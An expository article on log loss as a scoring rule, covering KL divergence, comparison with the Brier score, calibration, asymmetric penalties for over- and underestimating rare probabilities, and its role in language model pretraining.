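# Which prediction errors log loss penalizes heavily and which it barely notices

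## What log loss measures

Log loss scores predictions stated as probabilities. It equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. A predictor that was certain and right scores zero, and the score rises as the probability given to the actual outcome falls. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the rule back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Epidemiologists use it to evaluate disease forecasts, and AI developers train language models by minimizing it.

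Log loss is attractive mainly because, on average, no prediction scores better than the true probabilities. Real predictors only approximate those probabilities, and near the minimum loss, some errors raise the average a great deal while others hardly change it.

### From a single loss to excess loss

Suppose that the true chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% has a loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.357 nats if it rains and −ln 0.3 = 1.204 nats if it stays dry. The nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms. Over many such days it rains 70% of the time, so the forecaster's average loss is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats a day. A colleague who says 60% has a loss of 0.511 nats on wet days and 0.916 on dry ones, or 0.632 on average. Her error of ten percentage points raises the average loss by 0.022 nats a day, calculated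 from the unrounded averages.

| Forecast of rain | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Average loss | Excess over the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 60% | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.632 | 0.022 |
| 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 | 0.778 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

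Even the forecaster with the right probability pays 0.611 nats a day. That floor is the entropy of the weather, the uncertainty left over when the forecaster knows the true chances and nothing more. In general, let p(x) be the true probability of outcome x and q(x) the predictor's. The expected loss of q is −Σ p(x) ln q(x), and the entropy is the same expression with p in place of q. Excess loss is the difference between them, and it takes two lines to put it in its usual form:

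excess loss = −Σ p(x) ln q(x) + Σ p(x) ln p(x)

= Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ) = D(p||q)

The last quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution p to the prediction q. It is never negative. For any positive t, ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting t = q(x)/p(x), multiplying by p(x) and summing over x shows that −D(p||q) is at most zero, and equals zero only if q matches p everywhere. The minimum is therefore unique. The sum weights each error by the outcome's true probability, not the probability the predictor gave it.

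Betting makes the nat more concrete. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that if a gambler bets to maximize the expected logarithm of her bank, that logarithm grows on average by exactly the KL divergence between her probabilities and the bookmaker's. If she knows that the chance of rain is 70% and the bookmaker offers fair odds for 60%, her best strategy multiplies her bank by 0.7/0.6 on wet days and by 0.3/0.4 on dry ones. The average logarithm of those multipliers is 0.0216, which equals the bookmaker's excess loss and means that her bank grows by about 2.2% a bet.

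### The loss on one outcome and the expected loss

The log loss on a single outcome has no upper limit. If a forecast gives rain a 99.99% chance and the day is dry, the loss is 9.2 nats. If it gives rain a 100% chance, the loss is infinite. Expected loss weights the loss on each outcome by how often that outcome occurs, so a large loss on a rare outcome can add little to it.

The worse forecast may well score better on a single day. If the true probability of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says 60% has a lower loss on every dry day than one who says 70% (0.916 against 1.204). The 70% forecast is expected to do better on average only because wet days are more common. With these figures, it takes about 350 days for the expected gap between their average losses to reach twice its standard error, the typical size of its random variation.

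For rare outcomes, the extra loss from a wrong probability is many orders of magnitude larger when the event happens than it is on average. Suppose an event has a true chance of one in a trillion, and a predictor puts it at one in a quadrillion, a thousand times too low. If the event happens, the predictor's loss is 34.5 nats, which is 6.9 more than it would have been with the right probability. Averaged over all the occasions on which the event might have happened, the same mistake adds about six trillionths of a nat. Much of the confusion about "severe" penalties comes from quoting the loss when the event happens as though it were the average.

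The loss when an outcome that was given a tiny probability occurs is smaller than people tend to expect, because logarithms grow slowly. McCutcheon points out in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* that for a stated probability of one in a trillion, the loss is only about 40 bits (27.6 nats). But if a predictor gives zero probability to something that can happen, its loss is infinite when the event occurs, so its expected loss is infinite too, however rare the event.

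The average loss on a finite test set is the mean of the losses on the outcomes that occurred, so a single bad prediction can shift it. In *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, Ferrer (2022) warns that cross-entropy, as average log loss is usually called in machine learning, can become very large if a system gives almost no probability to the true answer on even one example. In a set of 1,000 examples, one true answer given a probability of one in a trillion adds 0.028 nats to the average, which is more than the entire excess loss of the forecaster who says 60%. If the set contains no such example, the same flaw barely affects the score.

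### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. Log loss is strictly proper because only those probabilities minimize its expected value.

Some natural-looking scoring rules reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain and announces a probability of q has an expected score of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest at q = 1, so she does best by announcing that rain is certain, which she doesn't believe. Using the logarithm of the probability as the score removes this incentive to exaggerate.

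Log loss is usually compared with the Brier score, another strictly proper scoring rule. Brier proposed it at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) so that forecasters would have no reason to hedge or game the system. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. (Brier's own version adds the same square for the "no" side, which doubles every score.) When the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 60% scores 0.22. The difference of 0.01 is the square of the 0.1 error in the probability, and it is the same for any error of that size, whatever the true chance.

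The Brier score and log loss both give the best expected score to the true probabilities, but they penalize confident mistakes differently. The worst possible Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast is 1, while log loss has no upper limit. Ferrer prefers log loss where extreme errors could have extreme consequences, such as when a system that reads medical images occasionally reports a zero probability of a tumor in a patient who has one.

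When there are three or more possible outcomes, log loss depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, while the Brier score also depends on how the rest was divided among the others. MacKay imagines a football match that Brazil wins. One player had given 55% to a win, 45% to a draw and nothing to a loss, and another had given 50%, 30% and 20%. Log loss ranks the first player higher because 55% is more than 50%. The Brier score ranks the second higher because that player divided the remaining probability more evenly. McCutcheon credits Shuford, Albert and Massengill with proving in 1966 that log loss is, up to a constant multiple, the only smooth proper rule that ignores the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur. People disagree about whether this is an advantage, since some meteorologists would rather give credit for a near miss.

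### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on 70% of the days for which they say 70%. Brier's paper contains an early check of calibration on 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, but only half the time when they put it at 80% or more. The forecasts were informative, since rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but the highest probabilities were far too high.

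A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still have a good deal of excess loss, which a check of calibration alone would miss. Suppose that half of all days have a 90% chance of rain, the other half have a 50% chance, and a barometer shows which kind of day it is. Someone who ignores the barometer and says 70% every day is calibrated, because it rains on 70% of days. His average loss is 0.611 nats, compared with 0.509 for a forecaster who uses the barometer. The difference of 0.102 nats is nearly five times the excess loss from saying 60% when the true probability is 70%.

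The example also shows that the "true probability", and with it the lowest achievable loss, depends on what the predictor can know. A better instrument lowers that minimum. Outside invented examples, nobody knows the minimum, so nobody can calculate excess loss from a score alone. Comparing predictors is safer. If two predictors face the same cases with the same information, the unknown entropy is the same for both, so the difference between their average losses estimates the difference between their excess losses.

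### Log loss in language models

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the probability was 5%, the loss is 3.0 nats. The loss for the whole text is the average over all its tokens. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the model to reduce this average over a very large body of text.

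Log loss suits the task because it adds up. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the loss on the passage is the sum of the losses on the tokens. MacKay notes that no other score has this property. The sum is also the length, in nats, to which an ideal compression scheme based on the model could shrink the passage, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, accordingly treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss.)

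Small differences in log loss can matter. OpenAI has published the average loss of its pretrained models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The slower rate means that a year of progress at a leading laboratory reduced the loss by about as much as a forecaster adds to their average loss by saying 60% when the chance of rain is 70%.

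Pretraining loss measures only the model that pretraining produces. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers teach the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Any guarantee that log loss provides about the pretrained model may therefore not hold for the product people use.

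### Near the minimum

A strictly proper loss function makes the true distribution the best prediction, but strict propriety doesn't determine how other predictions compare. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, observe that the promise of "honest forecasting" formally holds only for a forecaster who knows the true distribution, which is rare. Everyone else is choosing among wrong forecasts, and the choice depends on which errors the loss function penalizes most. Log loss penalizes a small error roughly in proportion to its square, so halving the error cuts the penalty to about a quarter, and a predictor can approach the minimum loss while many of its probabilities are still somewhat off.

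Views differ on which errors a predictor can still make when its log loss is near the minimum, and on how much those errors add to the loss. One view is that log loss is too severe, because a single zero or near-zero probability for something that then happens can outweigh any amount of good forecasting elsewhere. A more favorable view is that log loss exposes every detectable bias, because if some test can tell a model's outputs from real data, correcting the model by that test would lower its loss. A third view is that the correction may lower the loss so little that training never makes it, and a bias that adds a negligible number of nats can survive while mattering a great deal to the people who rely on the prediction. The disagreement matters for estimates of rare disasters, and for proposals such as the "Scientist AI" of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026),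 which base their case for safety on the accuracy of a trained predictor.

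## How the cost depends on the size, place and direction of an error

The rival views of log loss start from the same arithmetic. For small errors, one formula gives the penalty, which depends on the size of each error and the probability it affects. For larger errors, the penalty also depends, often heavily, on whether the predicted probability was too high or too low.

### The cost of a small error

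Let p(x) again be the true probability of outcome x, and write the prediction as q(x) = p(x) + δ(x), so that δ(x) is the error. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the errors add up to zero. The excess loss is

D(p||q) = −Σ p ln(q/p) = −Σ p ln(1 + δ/p)

When r is small, ln(1 + r) is close to r − r²/2. With r = δ/p, this gives

excess loss ≈ −Σ δ + ½ Σ δ²/p = ½ Σ δ²/p

since the first sum is zero. The ratio δ/p is the relative error, meaning the error as a fraction of the true probability. Because δ²/p equals p(δ/p)², the excess loss is about half the average squared relative error, with each outcome counted as often as it really occurs.

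In *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, Jukić and Titov (2026) derive the same expression for a language model's next-token probabilities and show that it stays the same if p and q are swapped in the KL divergence. Squaring removes the sign of each error, so at this level of approximation the penalty is the same whether a probability is slightly too high or too low by the same amount.

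For a yes-or-no event, an error of δ in the probability of "yes" means an error of −δ in the probability of "no", so the formula becomes δ²/(2p(1 − p)). If the chance of rain is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, the formula gives a penalty of 0.01/0.42 ≈ 0.024 nats, close to the exact value of 0.022. The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and approaches zero near 0% and 100%, so log loss penalizes an error of a given size more when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible. It penalizes an error of a tenth of a percentage point about 25 times as heavily when the true probability is 1% as when it is 50%.

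The formula requires every relative error to be small, and this condition is easy to violate. An error of one percentage point is a relative error of 2% when the true probability is 50%, but 100% when the true probability is 1%.

### Equal costs as equal distances

The formula also describes a distance between distributions, if each one is plotted as a point whose coordinates are the square roots of its probabilities. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so all the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 (or on a quarter circle, if there are only two outcomes). A small change δ in a probability p changes its square root by about δ/(2√p), so the point moves a squared distance of about ¼ Σ δ²/p, which is half the excess loss. Small errors with the same excess loss therefore lie at about the same distance from the true distribution, wherever on the sphere it is.

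Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues (2023), in *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance*, use a sphere of radius 2, which makes the excess loss about half the squared distance when the error is small. They trace the idea to Harold Hotelling in 1930 and C. R. Rao in 1945. For a yes-or-no event, the distance between the probabilities p and q is 2|arcsin √p − arcsin √q|. A step from 50% to 55% is about as long as a step from 10% to 13.2%, or from 1% to 2.2%. If the true probability is the first number in each pair and the forecast is the second, the exact excess losses are 0.0050, 0.0048 and 0.0044 nats. The losses differ because the relative error grows from the first pair to the last, which makes the approximation less accurate.

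Apart from a change of scale, this is the only way of measuring small distances that gives the same result when someone divides the outcomes more finely without adding information. Suppose a forecaster flips a fair coin each day and splits "rain" into "rain and heads" and "rain and tails". An error of δ in the probability of rain becomes two errors of δ/2 in outcomes that are each half as likely, so the sum of δ²/p stays the same. Rain's contribution to the sum of δ², on which the Brier score depends, falls by half.

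Distance on the sphere also indicates how much data it takes to notice an error. For a small error, the difference in log loss between the prediction and the true probabilities has a variance across cases of about twice its average, the excess loss D. It therefore takes about 8/D cases for D to reach twice the standard error of the measured average. For the forecaster who says 60% instead of 70%, this rule gives 370 days, close to the exact figure of 350.

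The sphere picture fails when the errors are large. Two distributions on the sphere are at most a quarter of the way around from each other, while log loss has no upper limit. If an event has a true chance of 1 in 10,000, a forecast of zero is close to the truth on the sphere. Half the squared distance gives an estimated excess loss of 0.0002 nats, but the actual excess loss is infinite.

Jukić and Titov used this difference in an experiment. They trained language models to match the predictions of a copy of the same model that was given a worked solution to the problem. When they measured the mismatch with the KL divergence, treating the copy's predictions as the truth, all three models improved on problems like those in training but lost between 4.6 and 8.1 percentage points of accuracy on other mathematics tests. Jukić and Titov then used a measure based on square roots, which is nearly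 proportional to the KL divergence when the predictions almost match but does little to raise the probability of tokens that the model rates as very unlikely. With this measure, accuracy on the other tests rose 5.7 to 8.6 points above its starting level. Their method also penalized the model for changing too much during training and used a different optimizer, so the choice of measure may explain only part of the gain.

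### How scoring rules weight different probabilities

For yes-or-no events there is an exact formula that covers errors of any size. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that each smooth proper scoring rule has its own weight function ω(t), which says how much the rule counts errors near the probability t. If the truth is p and the forecast is q, then

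excess loss = ∫ (t − p) ω(t) dt, from t = p to t = q

The expected log loss of a forecast t is −p ln t − (1 − p) ln(1 − t). Its derivative with respect to t is (t − p)/(t(1 − t)), so the weight function of log loss is ω(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)). For the Brier score, ω is constant. When q is close to p, the integral is about ½ω(p)(q − p)², which for log loss is the small-error formula.

The weight ω(t) is how much the decisions of people with threshold t count. Suppose a precaution is worth taking for someone if the chance of the event is above t. On a suitable scale, a needless precaution costs this person t and an event without the precaution costs 1 − t. If the true chance p is below t, taking the precaution costs t(1 − p) on average and not taking it costs (1 − t)p, so taking it costs t − p more. A forecast of q leads the person to the wrong choice exactly when t lies between p and q. The integral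 adds up the average cost of these wrong choices over all thresholds, weighted by ω(t).

The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. Log loss gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so a person with a threshold of 1% gets about 25 times as much weight as one with a threshold of 50%, and a person with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 gets about 2,500 times as much. This weight is also the rate at which the log-odds ln(t/(1 − t)) change with t, so log loss spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds. Thresholds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 therefore get about as much weight in total as those between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

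Buja and colleagues consider this emphasis on extreme probabilities a drawback in some applications. If a model is too simple to be right everywhere, minimizing log loss may pull it toward both ends of the scale at once and leave it performing badly at both. They recommend a weight function concentrated around the threshold that people will use to make the decision. But they suspect that boosting, a popular machine learning method, works well in spite of the even steeper weight in its loss function, 1/(t(1 − t))^(3/2).

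Log loss penalizes an error of a given factor less when the true probability is smaller, even though its weight is large near zero. Suppose a forecast is m times the true probability p, and both are small. Near zero the weight is about 1/t, and the integral of (t − p)/t from p to mp is p(m − 1 − ln m), so for a given m the penalty is proportional to p. Under the Brier score the penalty is (mp − p)² = (m − 1)²p², which is proportional to p². If an event is a hundred times rarer, the penalty for the same tenfold error is a hundred times smaller under log loss and ten thousand times smaller under the Brier score.

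Parulekar and Liu (2026) give the general rule in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. If a loss has weight t^(−α) near zero, the penalty for misjudging a small probability p by a fixed factor is proportional to p^(2−α). The penalty would be the same for all rare events only if α were 2. Log loss has α = 1, so its penalty shrinks in proportion to p.

### What particular errors cost

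The table gives the exact excess loss for several errors, along with the figure from the small-error formula and the excess Brier score.

| True probability | Forecast | Excess log loss (nats) | Small-error formula | Excess Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 55% | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.0100 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.367 | 0.054 | 0.0098 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.010 | undefined | 0.0001 |
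| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00014 | 0.00004 | 0.0000000081 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00067 | 0.0041 | 0.00000081 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | infinite | 0.00005 | 0.00000001 |

When an event's true probability is 90%, forecasts of 80% and 99.9% are off by almost the same amount, and the Brier score rates 99.9% very slightly better. But relative to a forecast of 90%, the 99.9% forecast adds ten times as much expected log loss as the 80% forecast. This is because the event fails to happen one time in ten, and each time the 99.9% forecast loses 6.9 nats, against 1.6 for the 80% forecast.

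The fourth row covers probability given to outcomes that never happen. The small-error formula doesn't apply here because it divides by the true probability, which is zero. If a predictor moves a share ε of its probability to impossible outcomes and scales down the rest proportionally, every outcome that does occur gets 1 − ε times its proper probability. The excess loss is then −ln(1 − ε), which is about ε for small ε, so halving ε roughly halves the excess loss rather than quartering it.

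The loss from giving probability to impossible answers depends only on their total probability, however many there are. At most points in a text, the great majority of the tokens in a language model's vocabulary would make no sense. If the model gives those tokens a combined probability of 1%, its loss rises by 0.010 nats per token. That is nearly half the yearly improvement that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in OpenAI's pretrained models before 2026.

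For the 1-in-10,000 event, the expected penalty for the tenfold overestimate is about a seventh of the penalty for saying 55% when the true probability is 50%, and for the tenfold underestimate it is about a thirty-sixth. Even a forecast of one in a trillion, which is a hundred million times too low, would add only 0.0017 nats. The expected penalty for an underestimate is infinite only if the forecast is exactly zero.

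### Rare probabilities that are too high or too low

Take an event with a small true probability p and a forecast of mp, where m is greater than 1 and mp is also small. The excess loss has one part for the event and one for its absence:

p ln(1/m) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − mp) )

The first part is −p ln m. The second is about (m − 1)p, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln(1 − mp) is close to −mp. The total is p(m − 1 − ln m), which matches the integral. Replacing m with 1/m gives the penalty for a forecast that is m times too low, p(ln m − 1 + 1/m).

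Log loss always penalizes the overestimate more. The overestimate's penalty exceeds the underestimate's by p(m − 1/m − 2 ln m), which is zero when m = 1. The derivative of this difference with respect to m is p(1 − 1/m)², which is positive for every larger m, so the difference keeps growing.

| Error factor m | Cost if too high, as a multiple of p | Cost if too low, as a multiple of p |
| --- | --- | --- |
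| 1.1 | 0.0047 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 94 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 992 | 5.9 |

An overestimate takes probability away from the ordinary outcome, so log loss penalizes it on almost every occasion. When m is large, the average penalty is close to mp, the forecast itself, because the predictor has in effect given nearly all of that probability to something that doesn't happen, as in the fourth row of the earlier table. Log loss penalizes an underestimate only when the event occurs, and the penalty then rises with the logarithm of the error. Increasing the error from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1,000 only quadruples the average penalty for underestimation.

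Whether a scoring rule penalizes overestimates or underestimates of this kind more heavily depends on how steep its weight function is near zero. Parulekar and Liu, who were designing a score for rare events, proved that a rule with weight t^(−α) penalizes overestimates more when α is below 3/2 and underestimates more when α is above 3/2. Log loss (α = 1) and the Brier score (α = 0) therefore penalize overestimates more, while the boosting loss (α = 3/2) is exactly at the threshold.

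If two forecasts miss a probability below 50% by equal amounts instead of equal factors, the comparison reverses and the underestimate has the larger excess loss. Let p be the true probability, and compare forecasts of p − γ and p + γ. By the integral formula, their excess losses are ∫ u ω(p − u) du and ∫ u ω(p + u) du, where u runs from 0 to γ. The weight ω(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)) rises as t moves away from 50%, and p − u is farther from 50% than p + u is, so the first integral is larger. For example, if the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% has an excess loss of 0.0141 nats and a forecast of 1.9% has one of 0.0026 nats.

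Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved this result in a different way and described it in terms of confidence. When two forecasts miss by the same amount, log loss gives a better score to the less confident one (the one with more entropy). The Brier score scores them equally, and the spherical score gives a better score to the more confident one. The spherical score is a proper rule that divides the probability of the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities.

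The two results are consistent because they compare the same underestimate with different overestimates. If the truth is 1%, log loss penalizes a forecast of 0.1% more than one of 1.9%, but much less than one of 10%, for which the penalty is 0.0713 nats. So it is misleading to say that log loss is "harder on underestimation" without specifying the overestimate used for comparison. For rare events, it is usually more natural to compare errors by the same factor, since people's estimates of a small probability often differ by a factor of ten or more, and an overestimate that misses by the same amount as an underestimate can never be more than double the truth.

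### Predictions that are too sharp or too flat

An error can also affect a whole distribution at once. A prediction is too sharp if it gives too much probability to the likely outcomes and too little to the unlikely ones, and too flat if it does the reverse. A simple way to describe both is to raise every true probability to a power β and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

q(x) = p(x)^β / Z, where Z = Σ p(x)^β

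The prediction is too sharp if β is above 1 and too flat if β is below 1. Language model users often make this change on purpose by adjusting the temperature, which is 1/β. This change is an example of a tilt, a distortion that multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales.

Substituting q into the KL divergence gives

excess loss = ln Z − (β − 1) Σ p ln p

Z is also the average, under the true distribution, of exp((β − 1) ln p). For β near 1, the logarithm of such an average is approximately (β − 1) times the mean of ln p, plus half of (β − 1)² times its variance. The sum Σ p ln p is that same mean, so the first term cancels and leaves

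excess loss ≈ ½ (β − 1)² × variance of ln p

Suppose the chance of rain is 90%. The natural log of the outcome's probability is −0.105 on wet days and −2.303 on dry days, with a variance of 0.43. Raising both probabilities to the power β = 1.1 and rescaling them to sum to 1 moves the forecast to 91.8%. The approximation ½(β − 1)² × variance gives an increase in expected log loss of 0.0022 nats, compared with an exact increase of 0.0020.

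If all outcomes are equally likely, the variance is zero and sharpening adds no loss, because it doesn't change the prediction. The penalty is larger when the outcomes that occur have widely differing probabilities. Because the error is squared, the formula gives a model that is 10% too sharp a hundredth of the penalty it gives one that is 100% too sharp, although the formula is no longer reliable at 100%.

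For the normal distribution, or bell curve, the excess loss can be calculated exactly. Raising the distribution to the power β divides its variance by β and adds ½(β − 1 − ln β) to the loss. A forecast with twice the true variance (β = ½) adds 0.097 nats, and one with half the true variance (β = 2) adds 0.153. Replacing the leading ½ in the formula with p gives the excess loss from misjudging a rare probability p by a factor of two, where a probability that is too high corresponds to a forecast that is too narrow. The difference between the two directions grows with the size of the error. A variance ten times too large adds 0.70 nats, and one ten times too small adds 3.35.

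### Asymmetries in real forecasts

Buchweitz and colleagues proved that the same result holds for several other standard families besides the normal distribution, including the exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma distributions. For these too, log loss penalizes overestimating the spread less than underestimating it by the same factor. But it penalizes the underestimate less for the inverse gamma distribution, and it penalizes both errors equally for the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails.

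They found more exceptions among parameters that control a distribution's shape rather than its width, as in the Pareto and beta families, where guessing too low again adds less loss than guessing too high. Another exception is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many times an event happens when its average rate is λ. A forecast with m times the right rate has an excess loss of λ(m − 1 − ln m), which is the formula for a rare event with λ in place of p. If a hospital should expect 10 cases a week, a forecast based on a rate of 20 has an excess loss of 3.1 nats, and one based on a rate of 5 has an excess loss of 1.9. The higher rate gives a more spread-out forecast but a larger loss, so it is only a rule of thumb that log loss favors flat forecasts.

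When the true distribution is symmetric, log loss penalizes a forecast equally for being centered too high or too low by the same amount. The penalties may differ when the distribution is skewed. Covid-19 death forecasts typically have a long tail toward high numbers, and when Buchweitz and colleagues shifted them up or down by the same amount, the ones shifted down scored better.

Buchweitz and colleagues also looked for the effect of spread in the rankings of real forecasters. They used the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions of deaths in each US state, one to four weeks ahead. They ranked ten leading forecasters on the period from April 2020 to March 2023, once by log loss and once by continuous ranked probability (CRP) loss. CRP loss adds up the Brier scores for "at most y deaths" over every number y, and it penalizes a forecast that is too wide more than one that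 is too narrow by the same factor. The four forecasters with the widest predictions ranked an average of two places higher under log loss than under CRP loss. The four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under CRP loss. One team came second under CRP loss and sixth under log loss.

Ten forecasters are a small sample, and those with wide predictions may differ from the others in other ways too. But the same pattern appeared in the M5 competition, where teams forecast retail sales. A third test, on climate models, isolated the effect of spread. Buchweitz and colleagues took 30 models' simulations of summer temperature extremes and corrected their averages at each location to remove that source of error. Where a model's distribution was too narrow, they replaced it with one too wide by the same factor. The average KL divergence fell for all 30 models. In the opposite test,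 replacing distributions that were too wide with ones that were too narrow improved the measure that corresponds to CRP loss, again for all 30.

These comparisons hold the truth fixed and vary the forecast. A forecaster has to choose a forecast without knowing the truth, and this reverses the asymmetry. If she says 1%, her excess loss is 0.144 nats when the true probability is 10% and 0.0067 nats when it is 0.1%. The same reversal applies to spread, because a given forecast has a larger excess loss when the truth is wider than when it is narrower by the same factor.

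For this reason, forecasters who expect conditions to change can lower their expected log loss by widening their predictions. Suppose a quantity has had a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and its future variance is equally likely to be 2 or ½. A forecast that keeps the variance at 1 has an expected excess loss of 0.125 nats. The best normal forecast has a variance of 1.25, the average of the two possibilities, and an expected excess loss of 0.112 nats. Buchweitz and colleagues call this hedging and say it qualifies the idea that proper scoring rules reward honesty.

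It is a mild one, because the forecaster in their example does not believe that the variance will be 1. She thinks the two possible distributions are equally likely, and they acknowledge that reporting an even mixture of the two would score better on average than any single normal curve. With a yes-or-no event, she can report the mixture. If she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, her honest forecast is the average, 5.05%, which has an expected excess loss of 0.033 nats. A forecast of 1%, midway between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, has an expected excess loss of 0.076 nats.

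## The view that log loss punishes omissions too severely

Critics have objected that expected log loss is infinite when a forecast rules out something possible, and that it is small when a forecast gives some probability to things that never happen. People who compare forecasters have objected mainly to the infinite penalty. Researchers who build generative models, which produce text or images by drawing from a learned distribution, have objected to the combined effect. A model penalized so heavily for omissions spreads some of its probability over poor answers, which barely raises its loss.

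### Selten's objection

The economist Reinhard Selten made the best-known case against log loss in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), which favors the Brier score. In a passage that McCutcheon quotes, Selten complains that log loss makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call an extremely improbable event impossible. He also thought log loss was too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. Theorists rarely have good grounds for choosing 1 in 10 billion over 1 in 100,000, yet the choice may decide which of two theories scores better.

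In Selten's example, the true chance is 1 in 100,000 and a theory assigns 1 in 10 billion. Its expected excess loss is about 0.0001 nats per case, a fiftieth of the excess loss from assigning 55% when the truth is 50%. But if the event happens, the theory falls 11.5 nats behind one that assigned the right probability. In a study of 100 cases, a theory that assigns 55% instead of 50% every time has a total excess loss of only about 0.5 nats, so a single occurrence of the rare event would far outweigh it. In a study of a million cases, the rare event should happen about ten times, giving the theory that underestimated it a total excess loss of about 105 nats, compared with about 5,000 for the 55% theory. Selten's worry therefore applies mostly to small data sets in which something very unlikely has happened.

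Even there, a theorist can avoid most of the penalty. If she has no reason to prefer one of the two numbers, her honest forecast is their average, about 1 in 200,000. If the event happens, her loss is only 0.7 nats higher than if she had forecast 1 in 100,000.

Selten formalized this complaint by calling a scoring rule hypersensitive if two distributions can be arbitrarily close, measured by the ordinary distance between their lists of probabilities, while the expected penalty for mistaking one for the other is arbitrarily large. Log loss meets this definition, but the penalty for confusing two close distributions is large only when a forecast is extremely low. If an event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000, a forecast has to be as low as about 10⁻⁴³⁸ for its excess loss to reach one nat. McCutcheon makes the same point with a coin that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing on its edge or flying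 off into space. Forecasts of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁵⁰ for that outcome have excess losses of only about 0.0001 and 0.001 nats. A forecast with a billion zeros after the decimal point would have an excess loss of about 23,000 nats, which McCutcheon considers appropriate.

Some very small probabilities are well founded. A knockout tournament with 64 players has 2⁶³ possible sets of results, and even the most likely set may have a chance of only about one in a billion. Nobody could judge such a number directly, but a forecaster can estimate a probability for each match and multiply them. The probability that a language model gives to a whole passage is also small because it is the product of many probabilities.

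### Should the penalty be symmetric?

Selten preferred the Brier score partly because it has a property he called neutrality. He argued that when one of two theories is right, the other should have the same expected excess loss whichever one is right. The Brier score satisfies this because a squared difference stays the same when the two probabilities are swapped, but log loss doesn't. Suppose one theory gives an event a probability of 1% and the other gives it 1 in 10 billion. If 1% is right, the other theory has an expected excess log loss of 0.174 nats. If 1 in 10 billion is right, the 1% theory has an expected excess log loss of only 0.010 nats. A critic can therefore call log loss too sensitive in the first case or not sensitive enough in the second.

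Log loss is never less sensitive than the Brier score in absolute terms, however. Pinsker's inequality implies that excess log loss in nats is always at least as large as the excess Brier score, even in Brier's own doubled version. The asymmetry also reflects a real difference in how quickly evidence accumulates. If the event has a 1% chance, it will happen after about 100 cases on average, and a single occurrence favors the 1% theory over the 1-in-10-billion theory by a factor of 100 million. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, the event will almost certainly not happen, and it takes nearly 700 cases without the event for the 1% theory to fall behind by a factor of 1,000.

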